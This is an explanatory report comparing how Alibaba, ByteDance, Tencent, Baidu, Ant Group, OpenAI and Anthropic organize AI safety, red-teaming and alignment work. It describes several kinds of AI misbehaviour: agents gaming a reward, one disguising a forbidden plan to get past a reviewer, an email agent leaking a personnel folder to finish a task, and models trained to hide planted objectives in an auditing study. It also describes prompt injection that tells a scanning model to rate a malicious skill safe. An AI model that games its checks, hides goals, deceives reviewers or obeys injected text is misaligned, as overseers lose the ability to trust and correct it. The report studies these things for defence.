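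UDN's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控* adds that the department will try to reduce both abuse and "behavioural deviation" as models become more capable and autonomous, which correspond closely to misuse and misalignment. UDN mentions cyberattacks by escaped agents as background, and IT Home cites recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that acted without instructions. The timing suggests these incidents influenced the decision, though reports of the email do not give them as Seed's reason.

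ByteDance has confirmed part of this on its own website, where ByteDance Seed invites "10 top researchers worldwide" to join its Alignment & Preparedness Team. IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI* quotes a blog post in which Seed promises long-term investment. The planned research includes safety training throughout a model's development, automated searches for vulnerabilities, and test environments for agents. It also includes tools to monitor and explain what a model does, which are especially relevant to a search for hidden goals.

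The jobs are in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Seed says the team will have computing power comparable to its frontier-model teams, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. If Seed keeps this promise, it will matter more than the number of recruits, because repeatedly retraining and testing large models takes a lot of computing power. But Seed made the promise while recruiting, when companies have an incentive to promise a lot.

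### An older alignment team at ByteDance

ByteDance had an Alignment team before this one. On an older page about its Doubao models, ByteDance describes that team's work as instruction tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which replies people prefer. Developers then train the first model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

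These techniques can make a model safer, but developers use them just as often to make a chatbot more helpful or pleasant. Because some of the new department's staff come from the Chat team, it could keep using the older meaning of alignment. Its plans for monitoring, explaining behaviour and testing agents suggest a broader role, though it is too early to judge the department by its research.

The department's mix of duties most resembles that of Meta's combined preparedness, red teaming and alignment team. It will apparently train models, build their guardrails and evaluate them. Combining these jobs makes it easier to act on a bad test result, but staff may end up evaluating their own fixes. Seed says it will seek independent testing and work with outside researchers, which could help if the outsiders are free to publish their findings.

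Press reports call Seed the first frontier laboratory in China to set up a separate department for safety and alignment. The claim appeared in The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, and several other outlets repeated it, so their reports add little evidence. The claim also depends on what counts as separate, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already recognized dedicated safety teams at Alibaba and Z.ai, and Seed had its own Responsible AI team. The new department seems to differ in having "alignment" in its name and its own head, who reports directly to the head of the laboratory.

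### The four questions for both companies

In the table, "confirmed" means that the company has said so publicly, and "reported" means that the claim comes from journalists or outside reviewers.

| Question | Alibaba | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests a model before release? | Confirmed: staff red-team models before deployment. Unknown: whether they belong to the Qwen team or the security team. | Confirmed: Seed's new team plans automated safety testing. Reported: it will build the evaluation system. |
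| Who shapes its behaviour in training? | Confirmed: Alibaba does safety fine-tuning and preference training. The Qwen team is the probable home. | Confirmed: an older Alignment team did such training. Reported: Seed's new department will do alignment training. |
| Who studies whether it might pursue goals of its own? | Reported: Alibaba has disclosed misalignment tendencies. Unknown: whether a standing group studies them. | Confirmed: the new team plans to monitor and explain model behaviour. Reported: it will work on behavioural deviation. |
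| Who can stop a release? | Unknown: Alibaba has no published safety framework that would settle this. | Unknown: the reported duties do not include this power. |

The Chinese regulator can refuse a filing, but ByteDance's staff could use a powerful agent inside the company for months before anyone filed it as a public chatbot. A regulator that then approved it based largely on content would still not know how the agent behaves when it has access to the company's own code.

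### Whether "housed in the security lab" fits

The phrase fits Alibaba only in part. Its security team does a recognized share of the work, and most of the methods in the 2025 chapter would be familiar to people from content moderation or risk control. But safety training has to involve the Qwen team, and a Qwen-branded guard model suggests that the model builders also do some of the protection work. Alibaba's priorities look like those of a compliance department even where staff work close to the model. Moving the security staff into the Qwen team would not change those priorities unless they were also given different questions to study.

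The phrase probably described ByteDance more accurately in the past. UDN reports that Chinese model teams had mostly handled safety and alignment within company-wide security and compliance systems, though Seed already had a Responsible AI team doing some of the work inside the laboratory. The August department is a poor example of a security lab because it mainly handles data. The October department belongs to the model laboratory and reports to its head. This gives it better access to training than a security department would normally have, but any reasons to delay a model go first to the person responsible for getting Seed's models finished.

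## Tencent, Baidu and Ant Group: model safety from security labs and fraud control

Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, set up Zhuque Lab in 2019 under its Security Platform Department, a year after Microsoft started its AI Red Team. Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, developed its tools for testing and guarding language models in a security division used to dealing with organized fraud. Both companies publish a good deal about attacks on AI systems. Baidu's role is more visible in the rules it helped write.

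### Zhuque Lab and its scanner

Tencent has several security labs, including Xuanwu and Zhuque. Zhuque Lab works on the security of language models and agents, the use of AI in security work, and the detection of AI-generated text and images. The lab says it has helped Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and open-source communities such as Hugging Face fix critical vulnerabilities. It also built AI-Infra-Guard, a free tool that other companies can use to test their AI systems.

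Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Time for an AI Health Check* (2025) argues that the tool is needed because jailbreaks are only part of the problem. Attackers can also target the servers a model runs on or the plugins it uses. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides these targets into four layers and checks each for faults with a different method.

| Layer | Example of a fault | How AI-Infra-Guard looks for it |
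|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A model server that anyone on the internet can use | Fixed rules about known software and versions |
| Tools and skills | A tool whose description contains hidden instructions | A language model reads the code and descriptions |
| Agent behaviour | An agent that reveals its credentials | A language model questions the agent over several turns |
| Model | A model that answers an encoded request for weapons instructions | Many jailbreak attempts, which a language model judges |

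Most of the tools are programs that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Skills are packages that a user installs to give an agent a new ability.

Yang and colleagues argue that each layer needs its own kind of evidence. Checking a version number can establish that a server runs vulnerable software, but no fixed rule can decide whether someone has jailbroken a model, and one failed jailbreak attempt is weak evidence that the next hundred will fail. They recommend the least resource-intensive method that gives sufficient evidence. This is sensible engineering and explains the tool's design, but it doesn't show how well the tool works. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule counts describe the tool's scope, not its effectiveness.

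### One scan, step by step

A bank that wants to know what AI software its departments have installed can give AI-Infra-Guard a range of network addresses. The scanner sends requests to each address and compares the responses with 107 fingerprint rules. The rule for Dify, a platform for building agents, checks for "Dify" in the page title or for a known icon.

Once the scanner has identified Dify, it sends another request to find the version. AI projects use unusual version labels. For example, llama.cpp uses build numbers such as b7824, and other projects call the current release "latest". The scanner converts these labels into numbers it can compare and treats "latest" as the highest possible version, so a copy installed under that label a year ago and never updated could look safer than it is.

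The scanner then checks the software and its version against 1,443 vulnerability rules. A typical rule covers every version below a certain number, such as 0.8.0. The bank gets a list of problems, the severity of each, advice on fixing them and an overall score.

Some of the scanner's findings are much stronger than others. If a server returns an agent's configuration file when the scanner requests it, the exposure is nearly proven. A match between a software version and a published warning is ordinary evidence. But 87 of the rules specify no version, and when the scanner can't determine which version is running, it reports every warning that might apply. Zhuque's developers chose this so the scanner would miss fewer vulnerabilities. They told Help Net Security (*AI-Infra-Guard*, 2026) that false alarms in this part of the tool depend purely on how accurately it identifies software. That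 seems too simple, because the scanner could identify Dify correctly, fail to find the version, and warn the bank about a vulnerability its engineers had already fixed.

By September 2026 the tool covered more than 1,600 known vulnerabilities. Its users include the Chinese banks ICBC and China Merchants Bank, the carrier China Telecom and the computer maker Lenovo.

### When the scanner reads an attacker's text

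Judging a skill is harder than matching a version because the scanner has to work out what the skill is for. Zhuque Lab's scanner uses a language model chosen by the user for this. On SkillTrustBench, a set of 5,520 human-labelled samples, it wrongly flagged between 1.20% and 18.67% of harmless skills, depending on the model.

The difference matters a lot because most skills are presumably harmless. If a company had 1,000 skills and ten of them were malicious, the best model would raise about 12 false alarms and the worst about 185. Nearly all of the worst model's flags would be wrong even if it caught every malicious skill.

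The scanner is also vulnerable to the attacks it looks for. A malicious skill can include a sentence telling the scanning model to rate it safe. Zhuque's developers now put the skill's text in a marked block and instruct the model to treat it as data. They told Help Net Security that this significantly reduces simple and moderate attacks but is "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee". The open-source version has no login, although it holds the access keys for every model it tests, so the developers advise users to put it behind a separate access control.

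The tool's agent test uses a language model as an adversary that tries to extract secrets, misuse the agent's tools or get it to follow hidden instructions. This could well reveal that an email agent obeys instructions hidden in white text in an invoice. But the agent that leaked files to finish a background check did so without an adversary. To find that kind of failure, a tester would have to think of giving the agent a rule, a deadline and an innocent user.

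Yang and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well a model keeps refusing when someone attacks it. Their jailbreak tests combine more than 26 attack methods with sixteen datasets and measure the share of attacks that succeed.

### Baidu and the rules for ERNIE

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, trains the ERNIE family of language models. It helped draft a Chinese safety standard for generative AI, along with Alibaba Cloud, Ant, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, according to a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CAICT, the state-backed institute, thanks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba for their help with its 2026 governance report.

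That report gives a fair idea of the work a model like ERNIE involves. CAICT wants developers to vet each source of training data, remove harmful material, and train and supervise the people who label the rest. After training, a professional security team should attack the model. Before launch, the company should test its filters and any outside data the model uses, and after launch it should keep checking for new weaknesses. The filing procedure makes part of this compulsory for public chatbots.

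Much of this work would fit naturally in a security department. Li Qi of Tsinghua University notes in BestHub's *2024 Large Model Security Practice Whitepaper Unveiled at the World AI Conference* that many companies are adapting older skills in data, information and system security to large models. Baidu's security staff probably do the same for ERNIE. But a company's name in a list of drafters shows only that it helped with the rules, not which department screens ERNIE's answers or whether the security staff can send a model back for more training.

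### From fraud control to Tianjian

In July 2023 Ant and Tsinghua University launched Yijian 2.0, a platform that uses generative AI to test other generative models. Li Junkui, technical head of Ant's security business group, said it imitates the organized online fraud and abuse that the Chinese industry calls the black market (*heichan*). In ITHome's *蚂蚁集团发布 AI 安全检测平台“蚁鉴 2.0”，用 AI 识别 AI 模型安全漏洞* (2023), he compares it to a hacker who never sleeps and spends all day looking for faults in a model.

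A developer connects a model to Yijian, which generates many questions meant to elicit bad answers. The platform tests for hundreds of risks in data security, content security and technology ethics. Ant offered its tests of safety, robustness and explainability free to developers worldwide.

Tianjian, the defensive counterpart, consists of fence, scenario and rapid defences, according to AntTech's *Key Insights from Wang Weiqiang’s Speech on Large‑Model Security*. Wang is chief scientist of Ant's security laboratory. BestHub's *Ensuring Trustworthy and Secure AI* explains that the fence checks the user's question for risky intent, the scenario defence assesses the question in its context, and the rapid defence lets staff respond quickly to a new kind of risk.

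A customer might ask a financial assistant which fund is certain to double his money by next month, and Ant's fence might detect nothing criminal in the question. But a promise of certain profit is much more dangerous in an app where the customer can buy the fund than in a reply to someone writing a novel. The scenario defence is meant to handle such differences. Ant also keeps a large store of approved safety knowledge to steer the model's reply. If customers found a new wording that got past these defences, staff would add a rapid defence while they worked on a lasting repair.

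Ant uses testing to improve its defences, and defence work to improve its testing. Before launch, it attacks the model and uses the attacks to produce examples for further training. After launch, staff reconstruct attacks from real use to learn how they worked. Microsoft's red team and the developers of Phi-3 went through similar break-fix cycles. BestHub's *2024 Generative Large Model Security Assessment White Paper Released* names Ant's assistant, Zhi Xiao Bao, as a product that uses both Yijian and Tianjian.

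Ant's figures mostly measure volume. In the speech, Wang cited billions of risk samples screened every day and tens of thousands of test questions generated. Wang also claimed a significant fall in the raw model's rate of risky output, but didn't give the rate before or after. These figures show that Ant is used to running fraud and content checks on a huge scale, but they are poor evidence of how often Tianjian makes a mistake.

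The Tianjian name also covers content control unrelated to chatbots. According to BestHub's *How AI Large Models Are Revolutionizing Multimodal Content Safety*, Ant uses a Tianjian platform to check Alipay's investment forum, live streams and short videos. This supports the idea that Ant extended existing risk control to language models. Wang gave a legal reason for this extension. He said content control used to deal with what users posted, but companies that provide a model are now liable for what it writes.

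Other parts of Ant's security work are closer to Zhuque's. Chinaz's *蚂蚁集团成立天象安全实验室，聚焦大模型基础设施及Web3安全* describes the Tianxiang laboratory, which examines the outside libraries, plugins and frameworks that developers use to train and run models. In April 2024 Wang and a colleague from Ant were lead authors on an international method for testing how well language models withstand attacks. *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (Wang and Peng, 2024) lists staff of OpenAI and Anthropic as co-chairs of the working group.

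### A guard that reads the model's internal states

Ant's newer guard models come from its AI Security Lab. *SingGuard* (2026) checks text and images against a policy the user can change, somewhat like Meta's Llama Guard. The largest of its three versions is not always the best. On attacks in Ant's own benchmark that combine different media, the smallest version scored 0.916 out of 1, the middle one 0.749 and the largest 0.905.

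Ant Group (2026) followed this in July with a version for agents, meant to stop prompt injection and similar attacks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists Wang Weiqiang among its supervisors, so there is some continuity of people between Tianjian and the newer tools.

SingProbe, from August 2026, checks conversations using a language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that the model already computes for each token (a word or part of a word). By contrast, an ordinary guard model has to reread the conversation after another model has written it. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a small program, called a probe, that turns the hidden states from several layers of the model into ten scores at every token. Eight scores classify what the user seems to want. The other two estimate whether the reply so far is unsafe and whether the model is making something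 up. The company can stop the reply as soon as a score gets too high.

Training the probe is difficult because most datasets label a whole reply as safe or unsafe, but a dangerous reply often begins harmlessly. A probe trained to treat every token in such a reply as unsafe would start to flag harmless phrases like "Certainly, here are the steps". Ant's researchers therefore give each token a weight proportional to exp(βp/T), where p is the probe's current risk estimate for that token, T is a constant, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the probe's predictions spread out.

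Early in training, β is close to 0 and all tokens count almost equally, so the probe's first scores have little effect on the weighting. Later, the tokens that the probe scores as riskiest count more. In an unsafe reply these are usually the harmful ones, so the harmless opening has less influence. Training also corrects the probe's false alarms, which are the tokens that get the most weight in a safe reply.

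The lab tried this on Ant's own model, Ling-3.0-flash, and measured less than 0.5% extra computation. It also released versions for other developers' models, 29 in all. Anthropic and Alibaba had already built such guards for their own systems, so the main advance is that others can now use one. The comparisons that favour it over ordinary guard models come from Ant itself.

Seven of the eight categories for the user's question are risks, including sexual content, crime, attacks on agents and cruelty to animals. One is "Politically Sensitive Content". Alignment researchers also train probes on hidden states, hoping to detect deception that isn't visible in a model's text. Ant's method might help them, but Ant trained its probe on labels for forbidden or false content and did not train it to recognize a model that is hiding a goal.

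### Six percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning

Ant and CAICT together tested the full 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, they found that 6% of the reasoning processes involved "sensitive categories", and CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk".

ChinAI's account doesn't define those categories. Based on the term "content security", a reasonable guess is that they resembled the content prohibited under Chinese rules, which would include political subjects as well as crime, violence and sexual material. Ant's later guard models have categories for most of these. Without the definition, the 6% can't be compared with results for other models.

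The 6% figure is high if the testers asked ordinary questions, but rather low if they were trying to provoke the model. R1 might also have gone through the facts about a forbidden subject only to decide that it should decline, and a filter that checks only the answer would then flag nothing. But users of R1 can see the reasoning, so a company that has to keep forbidden content from users has a good reason to filter both.

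An alignment researcher would be interested in a passage where the model planned to get around a rule, but such a passage might not contain any sensitive words. The joint test is therefore a good example of risk control applied to a new kind of text, but it does not show whether R1 was misaligned.

### The labs and Microsoft's red team

Like Microsoft's AI Red Team, Zhuque Lab began within security work before chatbots were popular, and both teams found that they had to test entire systems as well as models. AI-Infra-Guard's infrastructure rules are meant to catch faults like the outdated FFmpeg that Microsoft's testers found in a video application, and its jailbreak tests serve much the same purpose as PyRIT.

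Ant, by contrast, came to model safety from fraud control, where many attackers change their methods every week and mostly want money. Speed and automation therefore matter more than devising one brilliant attack, which probably explains why Ant talks so much about rapid defences and the number of samples it handles. Microsoft's team also automates, but its published operations depend more on human judgement and on specialists from outside security. Zhuque and Ant may consult such specialists too, but their descriptions of their work focus on attacks, content and software.

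Microsoft's testers and Tencent's Zhuque Lab differ more in what they publish than in what they do. Microsoft's testers have described operations against their own company's products, including some that succeeded. Zhuque Lab presents its tools, conference papers and vulnerabilities in other companies' software, but its public profile doesn't explain how it works with the team that builds Hunyuan, Tencent's family of language models. The lab has published how AI-Infra-Guard works, but not whether the tool's findings have ever delayed or changed a Tencent model.

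The law explains part of the difference. Microsoft largely defines its own categories of harmful content, while a Chinese company has to satisfy the regulator's list, which is why a guard model there would include a political category. Engineers who work on this list every month may have less time for other questions, but they also have a guaranteed place in the launch process, which a voluntary red team may not have.

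Making tools for outside customers favors filters and scanners. Shanghai First People's Hospital uses Tianjian to check medical output, and banks use AI-Infra-Guard. These tools have to work on models that the customer didn't train and can't easily change, so filters and scanners suit such customers much better than a method that requires retraining the model ten times and comparing the results. Microsoft has the same incentive, since it gives PyRIT away and sells security products, so it differs from the Chinese companies in degree.

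Agents may bring the labs closer to alignment questions. Ant and five universities have built Agent3σ, a platform that tests whether agents can finish realistic tasks safely. AntTech's *Ant Group and Five Universities Unveil Agent3σ* explains that older tests looked mainly at whether a model's output complied with the rules. Ant could use such a platform to study cases like the background check, though it may not do so.

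### Hunyuan, ERNIE and Ling

The security labs do only part of these companies' safety work. Hunyuan, ERNIE and Ling also have to be trained to refuse requests, which a scanner can't do. Wang says Ant fine-tunes its models on good answers and uses reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, which it calls human alignment. He mentions control over the output and "positive values" as aims. As at Alibaba, alignment here means producing acceptable replies, and the work probably involves the people who build the models.

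CAICT adds that Tencent has set up an organization for AI safety governance but does not describe its work. The organization could be a research group or a committee.

Chinese developers have published few safety test results for their models. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including Tencent and Baidu, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. World Journal's *路透：中國AI開發商僅對3.6%已發表模型公布安全測試*, which carries a Reuters report on the study, says that only 31 models had public safety results specific to the model, and only nine of those had them by the time of release. None of the developers had published test results on cyberattacks, biological risks or loss of control for a frontier text model.

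Ant was not one of the nine, and SemiAnalysis notes that the companies may test privately. A security lab also has reasons to publish that a model team lacks. Releasing a new scanner brings the lab users and conference invitations, but a model team that reported that Hunyuan had deceived its testers would mostly get bad press. The model teams' silence is therefore weak evidence that they do no research on misalignment, but there is no positive evidence that they do.

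Outside tests could change this. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, self-awareness and loss of control to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks, and CAICT usually publishes results without naming the models. If it starts testing for deception, Tencent, Baidu and Ant will need people who can find out why a model deceives, because a larger bank of forbidden questions won't help much.

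## OpenAI and Anthropic: separate alignment teams

OpenAI and Anthropic employ researchers whose main job is to find out why a model deceives its users or exceeds its instructions. Other staff at each company prevent misuse, test for dangerous capabilities and protect the computers that the models run on. OpenAI has reorganized these groups several times since 2023, most recently in July 2026.

### OpenAI's teams after July 2026

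Mia Glaese took charge of OpenAI's safety teams that month as vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head under Glaese, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Gizmodo describes Glaese as head of alignment too, so alignment research and product safety have the same boss. She reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, by the newsletter writer aidatumpoint.

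Safety Systems used to have a narrower job. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* reports that in December 2023 it was responsible for preventing misuse of existing models and products, while the Superalignment team worked on the safety of future systems smarter than people. By September 2026, Jain was also explaining to the press whether a new model was aligned well enough for release.

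It is less clear who tests for dangerous capabilities. This was the job of the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) points out that nobody disputes this division by subject, only whether these people still form a team. If they don't, the cybersecurity and self-improvement leaders could each miss that a model's hacking skills make its ability to improve itself more dangerous, and Jain would have to notice the connection.

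OpenAI's website has separate categories for safety and security news, but its *Safety* page labels a post of 29 October 2026, "How we detect frontier model misalignment", as security. The label suggests that OpenAI now treats monitoring its own models as partly a security task, much as Google does in its plan for rogue agents, though it doesn't show who did the work.

### Anthropic's teams

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. Its Safeguards group works to prevent misuse, and its Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Mrinank Sharma, who led Safeguards Research, resigned on 9 February 2026, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*. He wrote that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most, but gave no examples.

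The names suggest a fairly clear division of tasks, though Hubinger's title doesn't show whether he can delay a model. Some of the research also comes from the Anthropic Fellows Program, whose members work with the company's researchers. Fellows were lead authors on both experiments described below.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the early stages of model training at both companies, left Anthropic and accused AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A company can evidently have an established alignment team that does not yet know how to solve its main problem.

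### Testing an audit on models with planted secrets

Microsoft's red team usually picks a harm and looks for a way to cause it. An alignment auditor may get a model that seems to behave well and have to find out what, if anything, is wrong with it. It is hard to know whether an audit works unless somebody already knows the answer, so researchers test audits on models in which they have planted a problem.

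In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic's researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its developers scored it, and then to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams of human auditors found it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built on this work in *AuditBench* (2026). They note that people can't repeat the exercise once they know the hidden objective. They replaced the human teams with an AI auditor and built 56 models for it to examine.

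Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours. One model subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another, when given an impossible programming problem, wrote code that handled only the test cases and presented it as a complete solution.

The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, and had it play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the target behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which testers had seen PRISM-4 behave that way.

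After this training, the models often confessed when asked. The researchers therefore used an automated red team to extract confessions, had another model rewrite the replies to reveal nothing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half of the models, the training also penalized the original confessions.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It was told that the audited model had a planted behaviour, but not which one. It could chat with the audited model and change that model's instructions, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

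One model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor that only chatted with the model rarely found this, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. A better tool used many different prompts to make the model write the *user's* next message instead of its own reply. The model invented users who said they were from Anthropic, a trace of its training. The auditor then posed as researchers from several laboratories, compared the feedback and noticed the favouritism. With this tool, it succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on the version trained on conversations and 15 of 16 on the version trained on documents. Both versions had received the milder training against confessions.

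Across all 56 models, the choice of tool made a large difference:

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words the tool supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behaviour test | 30.9% |
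| Changes to the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The attempt to make models more honest backfired because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these false admissions. Petri's summaries were also a distraction, as auditors that read them questioned the model only about a third as often as auditors that could only chat with it.

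Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits a model's internal activity into features that people can label. For a model that was secretly biased against AI regulation, it raised the auditor's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, it found features about the format of programming tests, which were very close to the secret, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, since a tool can find good evidence without helping the agent that uses it.

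How a model had learned its secret mattered at least as much. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions, but in only 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and had the tougher training.

These results probably make auditing look easier than it is. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment does not measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that had none. An auditor with ten guesses could be wrong nine times and still count as successful. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour added by brief, narrow training may be easier to detect than one that develops gradually. If future models resemble the hardest ones here, an auditor like this would miss nearly four in five hidden behaviours.

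The three best tools do not need access to a model's internals, and a security red team could learn to use them. The researchers even used red teaming to make the models better at hiding. The alignment work consisted of choosing an unknown tendency as the target, building models with a known answer, and measuring how often the auditor was right. Microsoft's testers could do this too, but the work would not reveal faults in Microsoft's products, at least at first, and it would take time away from products that are about to launch.

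### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes using AI agents to remove the kinds of bad tendencies that auditors find. The ten failures it covers include deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy, here meaning agreeing with a user who is wrong. They also include jailbreaks and prompt injection, which security teams work on too.

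Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the failure out of a small open-weight model, and wrote a short paper about the method before getting any results. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their results and code on a forum.

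The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If the untrained model scores *b* on a benchmark and the trained model scores *s*, with 1 as a perfect score, the result is (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore gets 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* results. If a method brought no improvement on one benchmark, its overall score was zero, whatever it achieved on the others. They also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

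For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the original.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea and earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

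The contest was not very fair to the people, who submitted an idea and could not revise it, while the agents saw their scores and tried again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy measurements usually looks better than it really is. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. The scoring rule probably explains some of the zeros, because a researcher whose idea failed on one benchmark had no chance to fix it. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison and note that researchers at leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas.

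Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, a result that is harder to explain by the scoring than the first. But all the agents had read the same survey of published research, so even those that chose their own direction depended on earlier human work.

The study also included a model much closer to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for so little data, but Anthropic's full training has to address many problems that the audit did not measure.

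The automated researchers had alignment failures of their own. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score, but in a few they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, because much of this research has no benchmark and human judgement of it is unreliable. This could happen even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, and a company would then be confident in a model that it had failed to align.

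Chen and colleagues accept this limit and confine their claim to failures that somebody has already defined and can measure. This leaves out a lot, including the behaviour of the email agent that forwarded a personnel folder to finish a background check. That behaviour partly resembled reward hacking and privacy violation, two of the ten failures, but someone would have to recognize it and build several tests for it before an automated researcher could start to remove it.

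### Superalignment and what replaced it

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, for use over four years. OpenAI published no schedule for providing this computing power, so outsiders could not check whether the team was getting its share. ByteDance's Seed later made a similar promise to its own alignment team.

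The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever resigned on 14 May 2024 without publicly giving safety as a reason. Leike left two days later and publicly said that OpenAI had prioritized "shiny products" over safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and distributed its work among other research teams.

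Gizmodo describes a later team called Mission Alignment as an apparent successor. OpenAI closed it in February 2026 and gave its leader, Josh Achiam, the title of chief futurist. He resigned in July, a few days before the news of Heidecke's departure. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the reorganization as part of a long series of safety departures and disbanded teams.

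OpenAI's Preparedness team has also been unstable. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Madry, to other work in 2024 and was advertising for a new head in December 2025. It filled the post in early 2026, months before the dispute over whether the team still existed.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The three wrote an open letter asking the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. OpenAI said it dismissed them for breaking rules on handling sensitive information, not for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the investigation. David Robinson resigned the same month. Kommersant calls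 him the head of OpenAI's safety department, although Jain held the title of head of safety systems. Robinson argued that companies need new scientific results before they build much more capable systems.

OpenAI has not kept a separate alignment team's leaders and resources in place long enough to finish a four-year plan. This is a poor record for separate teams, but the company has kept up a good deal of the research. In its reply to the three researchers, it pointed to its alignment blog and to published tests of how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning. On 29 October it published an update to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

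Anthropic's record looks steadier, though the company is younger. El Observador counts twelve people who left the two companies with public warnings. The list starts with Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI, and only Sharma and Coxon left Anthropic. The count is a weak comparison because it includes only people who publicly explained why they left, and Coxon did not work on an alignment team.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

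OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was meant to carry out complex tasks in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex with less human help than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan after internal tests.

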